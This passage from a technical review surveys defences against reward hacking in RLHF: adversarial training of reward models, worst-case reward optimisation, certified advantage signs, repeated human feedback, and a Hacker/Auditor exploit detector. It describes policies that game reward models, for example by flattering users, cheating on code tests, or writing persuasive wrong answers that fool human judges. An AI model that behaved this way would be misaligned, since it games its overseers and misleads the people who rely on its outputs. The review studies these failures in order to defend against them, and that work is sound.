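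For a policy that can write anything, T contains every text, and the variation of a reward model's score is the full range of scores it can give to responses to one prompt. In the gibberish attack with a shuffled vocabulary, training raised the average score by about 62 points, so the range is at least that wide, and a bound that wide rules out almost nothing. Dai and colleagues expect the gap to be large, and possibly infinite, when the attacker's changes are unlimited.

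### Human attackers with no distance limit

A defender can also train on unrestricted attacks instead of limiting them to a norm ball. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried this on text and reviewed the project in September 2022. It wanted a system that, as far as it could tell, never continued a story with somebody getting injured. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize injuries and used it to filter a language model's continuations. Human attackers, helped by software that proposed word substitutions, looked for injuries the classifier missed, and the researchers then trained the classifier on those examples.

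The attacks improved more clearly than the defense. With the tools, contractors found a failure in the baseline classifier about every 13 minutes, at a cost of around $8 each. A member of the project first guessed that the word-substitution tool made attacks ten times faster, but in a later head-to-head comparison, the tools made attacks about twice as fast for the mild failures that contractors usually found. The researchers could set very conservative thresholds for the filter, and the same project member thought that an unassisted person would need several hours to find a clear failure in the final classifier, though nobody had tested this estimate when he made it.

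The project fell short of its original aim. Redwood then moved to simpler tasks, still with unrestricted attackers, and abandoned that work after several months because progress was slower than hoped. Removing the distance limit from training solves the mismatch between source and target in principle, but the defender can still train only on the failures that attackers find.

An early plan was to use the classifier as a reward function for training the language model, which would have directly tested the classifier under optimization. The published experiment instead used it to filter the language model's continuations. Filtering applies some selection, but the language model isn't trained on which continuations pass.

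### Reward models trained against several kinds of attack

Tamber and colleagues come closest to testing this kind of transfer on reward models. They attacked an undefended model with long searches, then trained versions of it to resist particular attacks and repeated the same searches on those versions. All versions started from the same 3-billion-parameter language model and used the same preference data.

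For the norm ball, they placed a random point inside an ℓ2 ball around the token embeddings, took one gradient step that raised the Bradley-Terry loss, and trained on the original and altered inputs together. For three other methods, they altered the text of each response and penalized the model if the altered version y′ outscored the original y:

w · max(0, r(y′) − r(y))²

If an edit raises the score by 0.5, the penalty is 0.25w, and if it lowers the score, the penalty is zero. Each edit was a simple change to characters or words, a token replacement guided by the model's gradients, or an unrelated sentence. A fifth method trained the model to give paraphrases the same score. The combined method used everything except paraphrases, because they had provided little protection.

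The tests used 100 prompts for which every model compared already ranked the preferred response first. Each prompt had three rejected responses to attack, so each editing attack was attempted 300 times. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded at medium training strength, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attempt counts as 512 steps.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Synonym-like swaps | Inserted sentences |
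|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 |
| Norm ball | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61) | 2.23 |
| Combined | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 |

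No training method included the synonym-like swaps, which a language model proposes. After training on the norm ball, the swaps still succeeded in 294 of 300 attempts, down from 298, though the attacker's search took about a third more steps.

Increasing the ball's radius did not improve protection against inserted sentences. These sentences raised the score in 3.97%, 1.99% and 4.01% of trials at the weak, medium and strong settings, compared with 2.33% for the undefended model. Any increase counts as a success here, so some of the increases may be tiny.

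These results may underestimate how much protection training within a norm ball can give. Tamber and colleagues chose the radius by its effect on held-out preference pairs, and even the model trained with the strong setting had to predict those pairs better than the undefended model did. A much larger ball might have given more protection but reduced accuracy. Their training attack also took only one step, whereas Mądry and colleagues used between 7 and 40. They report no attack inside the embedding ball, so their results don't show how robust the model had become to the adversary it trained against.

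Training on actual text edits gave more protection against other attacks. At its strong setting, training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of simple edits to 30.3%, but that of synonym-like swaps only to 89.7%, which was still the largest drop for synonym-like swaps in the study. Strong training on gradient-guided swaps also protected better against all three editing attacks than the combined method did at medium strength.

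Inserted sentences were a separate weakness, and training on them nearly removed it. If trials were independent, an attacker who tried 100 random sentences would have about a 3% chance of raising the score after this training, down from about 90%. The same training can make other attacks slightly easier. In rerankers, which order search results by relevance, the success rate of insertions fell from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%.

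None of the methods reduced accuracy much on standard benchmarks. The undefended reward model and the one trained on the ball both averaged 63.3%, and the combined one averaged 62.9%. Robustness also depends on things other than adversarial training. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 3 billion parameters and, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, no adversarial training held simple edits to 57.3%, lower than the combined method did. The version with 8 billion parameters was trained on the same 26 million preference pairs and did much worse, at 84.0%, so neither more data nor a larger model reliably replaces adversarial training.

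### Policies trained on the hardened reward models

Tamber and colleagues also trained policies against ordinary reward models and against combined ones, at two strengths of KL penalty. In the comparisons they report, the policy and the reward model each had 8 billion parameters. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to compare the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, presenting each pair in both orders.

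With a KL penalty of 0.01, the policy trained on the high-strength combined reward model won 46.5% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, lost 42.5% and tied the rest. With a penalty of 0.02, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but small. At the lower penalty, the average advantage was 0.07 on the judge's scale from −2 to 2. Most of the improvement over the starting model came from reinforcement learning itself, since policies trained on the ordinary reward model averaged 0.29 points above the starting model, compared with 0.34 for those trained on the combined one.

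The advantage probably does not come from higher accuracy on ordinary responses. The high-strength combined reward model scored 67.1% on benchmarks, compared with 66.9% for the ordinary one, and it was slightly worse on held-out preference pairs.

The policies trained on combined reward models also tended to move less from the reference policy, as measured by KL divergence per token. Tamber and colleagues take the smaller movement and better answers as signs of less reward hacking. The smaller movement alone does not seem to explain the better answers, because doubling the KL penalty in the runs with the ordinary reward model lowered their average advantage over the starting model from 0.29 to 0.21.

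That same result suggests that the runs ended before severe overoptimization, because a tighter penalty should have helped if the policies had passed their peak. The experiment therefore shows a modest benefit under fairly mild optimization, but can't show whether the combined reward models would withstand a much longer run. Bukharin and colleagues, by comparison, continued their test of Adv-RM retraining until the quality of ordinary runs declined.

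Using a language model as the judge also limits the evidence, because it may share some of the reward model's preferences, such as for longer or more confident answers, and would then reward the same exploit. No people rated the answers, and no gold reward model tracked their quality during training.

The policy runs also don't show how much the norm ball contributes, because the combined method pairs it with simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences. Those three account for most of the method's resistance to attacks in tests of the smaller reward model, but resistance to attacks may not predict which reward model trains the best policy. Measuring the ball's effect on the policy would take separate policy runs for each training method, including one with the ball alone, and Tamber and colleagues report none.

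## Bounding the reward model's error, and retraining it as the policy changes

A developer who trains a policy against a hardened reward model still relies on one fixed set of scores. The developer can instead assume that the scores are wrong by at most some amount, and train a policy that does well under any errors within that limit. The limit applies only to errors in the reward, so the policy can still write anything.

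### Training against the worst plausible reward

The simplest set of plausible rewards is an ensemble, which is several reward models trained separately for the same purpose. Suppose three of them score one response 5, 5 and −1, and another 3, 3 and 3. The averages are equal, but a cautious developer could use the lowest scores, −1 and 3, and so reward the second response more. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes this worst-case rule and a milder one, uncertainty-weighted optimization, which penalizes disagreement between the models. Neither rule helps when every model overrates the same feature, as happened in earlier experiments with ensembles.

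Results for ensembles vary widely. In tests by Beigi and colleagues, averaging several reward models reduced how often a policy abandoned correct answers when users disagreed, from 67.6% to 49.8%. In a summarization test by Ono and colleagues, a small policy trained with an uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat human-written summaries 6.1% of the time, down from 15.7% before training. Both tests used ensembles as a baseline for a competing method.

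An ensemble covers only the few rewards that its members happen to represent. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu and colleagues consider every reward R whose correlation with the proxy, over the reference policy's responses, is ρ. The policy then solves

max over π of min over R of E[R(x, y)]

where the expectation runs over the responses that π generates. Both the proxy and R have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Fixing these two numbers does not change which policy is best.

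The inner minimum has a closed form. Let p be the policy's average proxy reward and χ² its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The worst average true reward is

ρ · p − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − p²)

To see why, we can split the true reward into ρ times the proxy, which contributes ρ · p, and a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. The policy's movement away from the reference policy also has two parts, one that follows the proxy and one of size √(χ² − p²) that doesn't. In the worst case, the remainder of the true reward points in exactly the opposite direction to the part that doesn't follow the proxy.

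Suppose the reference policy writes four responses, A to D, equally often. The proxy gives A and B a score of 1 and gives C and D a score of −1, and ρ is 0.8. A policy that splits its output evenly between A and B has p = 1 and χ² = 1, so its worst-case reward is 0.8. A policy that always writes A has the same p, but its χ² is 3, and its worst-case reward is

0.8 − 0.6 × √2 ≈ −0.05

The reward that produces this result is −0.05 for A, 1.65 for B, and −0.8 for both C and D. It has the required correlation with the proxy, yet a policy that always writes A does slightly worse under it than the reference policy. The proxy scores A and B equally, so concentrating on A adds risk without raising the proxy score.

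The formula is exact, so no guarantee based on the correlation alone can be higher. For best-of-4 sampling at a correlation of 0.8, it guarantees a gain of at least 0.54, compared with 0.44 under the earlier chi-squared guarantee by Laidlaw and colleagues. For best-of-16, both give 0.19. Optimizing against every correlated reward thus leads back to a penalty on divergence, but the penalty is smaller for movement that the proxy explains. The policy may write anything in principle, but rare responses are still heavily penalized. If the reference policy never produces some response, the data contain no information about its reward, and the worst case has no lower limit.

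Liu and colleagues tested their method in five settings, including simulations of traffic and insulin treatment, and RLHF with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model standing in for the true reward. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and remained competitive on true reward. In the RLHF setting, an ensemble improved true reward only a little over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case reward than Liu and colleagues' method.

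The worst-case comparison favors the new method because that method optimizes worst-case reward. The comparison also leaves out runs that reached situations the reference policy never visited, where the worst case is unbounded. The researchers report separately how often those situations arose. The results on true reward are better evidence, but they are less striking.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the correlation ρ. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for RLHF. At that value, with normally distributed proxy scores, even best-of-4 sampling has no guaranteed gain.

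Limiting the adversary to a narrower set of rewards makes the worst case less extreme. In one version of the method, the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration in the traffic simulation, and the adversary chooses only the weights. A developer can read those weights to see which feature the policy is neglecting. This version did best when the listed features were the right ones and worse when the true reward included others. The researchers did not use it for RLHF, where the reward was a single score with no features to reweight.

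### A ball around the reward model's weights

Ono and colleagues put a norm ball around the reward model's parameters instead of around a response. Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on a variant of GRPO in which a response's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group. If the advantage has the wrong sign, it moves the policy in the wrong direction.

As in HARVE, the score is w·h, here plus a constant, with h standing for the response's features. If h̄ is the group's average features, the advantage of response j is

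A = w·(h − h̄)

Changing the weights w by a distance of at most ε can change this advantage by at most ε · ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can bring it to zero, beyond which its sign flips, is therefore

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues call Δ the certified sign-preservation radius. They then replace each advantage A with (1 − ε/Δ) · A, its worst value inside a ball of radius ε around w.

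For example, suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 10 from the group's average. Their radii are 0.5 and 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the first advantage falls to 0.4 and the second to −0.5, so training suppresses the second response even though it scored above average. SignCert-PO can also reinforce unusual responses, since one with an advantage of −0.5 and the same distance of 10 ends up with +0.5.

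Such reversals are common by design, because the method sets ε separately for each batch so that a chosen share of responses have radii smaller than ε. This share was 40% in a test that varied the group size.

The main experiments trained a proxy reward model on labels from a larger gold model. The table shows the percentage of each policy's responses that beat human-written ones, according to the gold model.

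| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO variant | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 26.9 |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 38.3 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 |

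BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO uses the reward model's training data to estimate where its scores are uncertain. SignCert-PO does neither, and it added almost no computing time. It had the highest win rate in five of six settings, including two not shown in the table, but some of the leads were small. With Qwen 1.5B on summaries, it did no better than ordinary training. Its largest gains came with small reward models and limited preference data. The researchers used the gold model to choose every method's hyperparameters, as Laidlaw and colleagues had done.

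There is some direct evidence that SignCert-PO works as intended. The share of advantages whose sign differed from the gold model's kept growing during ordinary training but stayed much lower under SignCert-PO. Responses with larger radii also agreed with the gold model more often. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would not have matched SignCert-PO's final gold score. But with a very weak KL penalty, both methods collapsed.

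The certificate guarantees that a response stays on the same side of the group's average for all final-layer weights w within Δ of the current ones, but not that this side is correct. If the network computes the same features for a sound answer and a persuasive wrong one, no change to w can give them different scores. The formula is exact only for changes to the final layer, although the radius did predict how robust the sign was to random changes to the whole network, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

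The radius can also be largest for the wrong responses. Δ can never exceed ‖w‖, and it reaches that limit when a response differs from the others exactly in the direction of w. If the reward model has learned to weight confidence heavily, a response that exaggerates confidence could have a very robust advantage. SignCert-PO is thus better suited to errors that depend on the exact weights than to a bias learned strongly from the preference data.

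### Can repeated feedback correct an exploited overseer?

New human judgments can expose a bias that analysis of a frozen reward model could not reveal. If people judge the policy's current outputs and developers retrain the reward model on the results, examples of an exploit enter the training data soon after the exploit becomes common.

Researchers disagree about how far this solves the problem. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organization FAR AI argued that many alignment plans rely on one learned system to train or check another, and that this overseer is likely to be exploitable. The main reply is that the overseer need not withstand attack indefinitely, because repeated human feedback corrects each error that the policy finds. On this view, a more robust reward model reduces the number of human labels needed but does not determine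 whether training succeeds.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove a bound that helps explain why fresh feedback works. They mostly study simulators, but the bound extends to learned rewards. Suppose that a policy produces no output more than κ times as often as that output appears in the data. For a reward model, the gap between the policy's average proxy reward and its average true utility is then at most

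κ × (average size of the error in the data)

Suppose an exploit makes up one in a million responses in the data, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points but scores every other response correctly. The average error is 0.00001, which no ordinary test would detect. If the policy comes to use the exploit 10% of the time, κ is 100,000 and the bound is 1 point, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates the policy's responses on average. If half the data instead comes from the current policy, the exploit makes up about 5% of the total, κ is at most 2, and the average error is 0.5, which is easy to detect.

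This supports the reply, but only for the policy whose outputs people have just judged. After developers retrain the reward model, the next policy may find a different error that is still one in a million in the data. The number of retraining rounds needed depends on how well each correction generalizes. Adv-RM's attack stopped working after two rounds, but nonsense images still fooled Nguyen and colleagues' MNIST classifier after 15 rounds.

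A cheaper alternative is to reuse old labels. Ono and colleagues describe earlier work that gives more weight to preference pairs that resemble the current policy's output. This helps when such pairs are underrepresented in the data, but it can't correct the reward model's errors on responses that nobody has judged.

Retraining also has to happen quickly enough as the policy changes. In one of the mathematics runs described earlier, training collapsed four steps after the exploit first appeared. A developer can restore an earlier checkpoint and collect labels on the failed outputs, so such a collapse wastes computation but does little lasting damage. In this case, the claim that robustness only saves labels and computing time seems right.

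It is much weaker when the exploit also fools the judge. Suppose people compare a sound answer with a persuasive wrong one and choose the wrong one 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward gives the wrong answer a lead of

log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Collecting a million more labels would only make the estimate of that lead more precise. Repeated feedback pushes the scores in the right direction only if judges prefer the better response more than half the time. In the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved most of a trained policy's wrong answers, which suggests that this condition can fail.

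Giving judges more time, better tools or the relevant sources may restore the condition. An AI assistant that checks claims could also help, but FAR AI's concern would apply to it too, because the assistant is a learned overseer and the policy might learn to write claims that get past it.

The other difficult case is an error that does harm before anyone labels it. A bad response in training is only text that a rater reads. But suppose a deployed agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and does something harmful in one out of 1,000, and the developer corrects its reward model once a week. The agent will cause about 70 harmful events before the first correction. This hardly matters if they are poorly formatted answers. For harms like a deleted database or the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the developer needs a safeguard that works the first time, because labeling them as bad behavior afterward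 does not undo them.

### Looking for errors on purpose

Repeated feedback usually collects judgments on whatever the policy happens to write. Dann and colleagues propose searching for the outputs where the learned model is most wrong. In their setting, the learned model is a simulator M̂ of a real environment M, and the aim is

min over M̂ of max over π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|

where V is the total reward that policy π would earn. A simulator can be accurate on average and still have one faulty transition that a policy visits again and again. This objective therefore asks for a simulator that no policy can exploit very much.

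To find such faults, the method trains a second policy whose reward is the size of the simulator's prediction error. This policy goes where the simulator is wrong, and the developers collect real data there to retrain the simulator. Dann and colleagues prove that the worst gap in value is at most a constant times the most error such a policy can accumulate. Because this is only an upper bound, the policy may find large errors that have little effect on total reward.

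In one demonstration, an agent had to pass through a gap in a wall, where a strong wind blew. Random exploration rarely reached the gap, and the first simulator predicted the wind badly. The search then concentrated on sampling around the gap, and the final simulator predicted the wind well.

In five robot-control tasks, the method cut prediction error in hard-to-predict regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. The comparison favors the new method, because the baseline learned only from an initial dataset that underrepresented those regions, while the new method could collect more data from them. In a later experiment, both methods had one million steps in the real environment. Policies trained entirely in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible real performance in all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's simulators failed in three.

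Dann and colleagues argue that RLHF has the same structure, with human intent in place of the real environment and the reward model in place of the simulator. They propose repeatedly training a reward model, training a policy to maximize it, having people judge the policy's outputs, and adding those judgments to the data. They report no experiments with language models.

Two differences make the transfer uncertain. A simulator's developer can compare each prediction with what happened, whereas a reward model's developer needs a person to judge the response. The proposed loop also gathers data with a policy that maximizes proxy reward rather than one that seeks out errors, so it would find overrated responses but miss good responses that the reward model underrates. The weaker baseline in the control experiments also gathered its data by maximizing reward, which hints that RLHF might benefit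 from a separate search for errors. This is only weak evidence, because the baseline also trained its simulator differently.

### A hacker and an auditor

Adversarial Reward Auditing, the method that Beigi and colleagues compared with Adv-RM, runs such a search on a reward model. Its exploit detector, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and trains against the Hacker, a language model that learns to write high-scoring responses. The Auditor outputs a probability a that a response is genuine, and the Hacker's reward is

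r(x, y) + λ · log a

minus a KL penalty. If the Auditor is almost certain that a response is an exploit, log a is strongly negative, so the Hacker has to look for exploits that the Auditor doesn't yet recognize. The Auditor then trains on the new ones, along with older exploits that it still finds difficult.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may really be good, so the method needs a way to choose examples of exploits. It compares each response with a pair that people have already judged. Suppose the preferred response scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 4. The Hacker's response then leads the preferred one by twice the gap between the pair. The method multiplies this ratio of 2 by one minus the similarity between two directions in the activations, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. A similarity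 of 0.1 gives a suspicion score of 1.8, and 0.9 gives 0.2. The Auditor learns from the responses with high suspicion scores.

In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward

r(x, y) · a^γ

When γ is 2, a response that the Auditor rates 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps about 4%. Those were the average ratings for genuine responses and exploits, respectively, in a test where the reward model scored the two groups almost equally.

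Beigi and colleagues tried retraining the reward model once on the Hacker's responses, without the Auditor. The policy then gave in to the user in 43.1% of cases and cheated on code in 32.3%, against 36.4% and 18.4% with the Auditor. The policy trained with the Auditor also scored higher on helpfulness, at 78.6 against 70.4, and almost matched ordinary PPO at 79.2. Finding exploits therefore accounts for part of the benefit, and using the Auditor adds more.

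The researchers attribute the difference to continuous checking, since a policy can eventually get around a reward model that developers repair only once. But the Auditor, like the reward model, stays frozen during the second stage, so the policy is still optimizing a fixed learned objective, though one that uses more of the reward model's internal information. True performance held up throughout their runs, and they argue that an Auditor trained against a deliberate attacker should withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. The Auditor missed between 5.2% and 8.6% of exploits, depending on the task, and the missed exploits might become more common in a longer run. The researchers also didn't compare their method with a reward model that developers retrain repeatedly on fresh human judgments.

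How well the Auditor generalizes depends on which exploits the Hacker found. Training on flattery helped it detect excessive length, and vice versa. For transfer between either of these and cheating on code, its score for ranking genuine responses above exploits ranged from 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may miss failures that come from the preference data, such as a persuasive wrong answer that people preferred.
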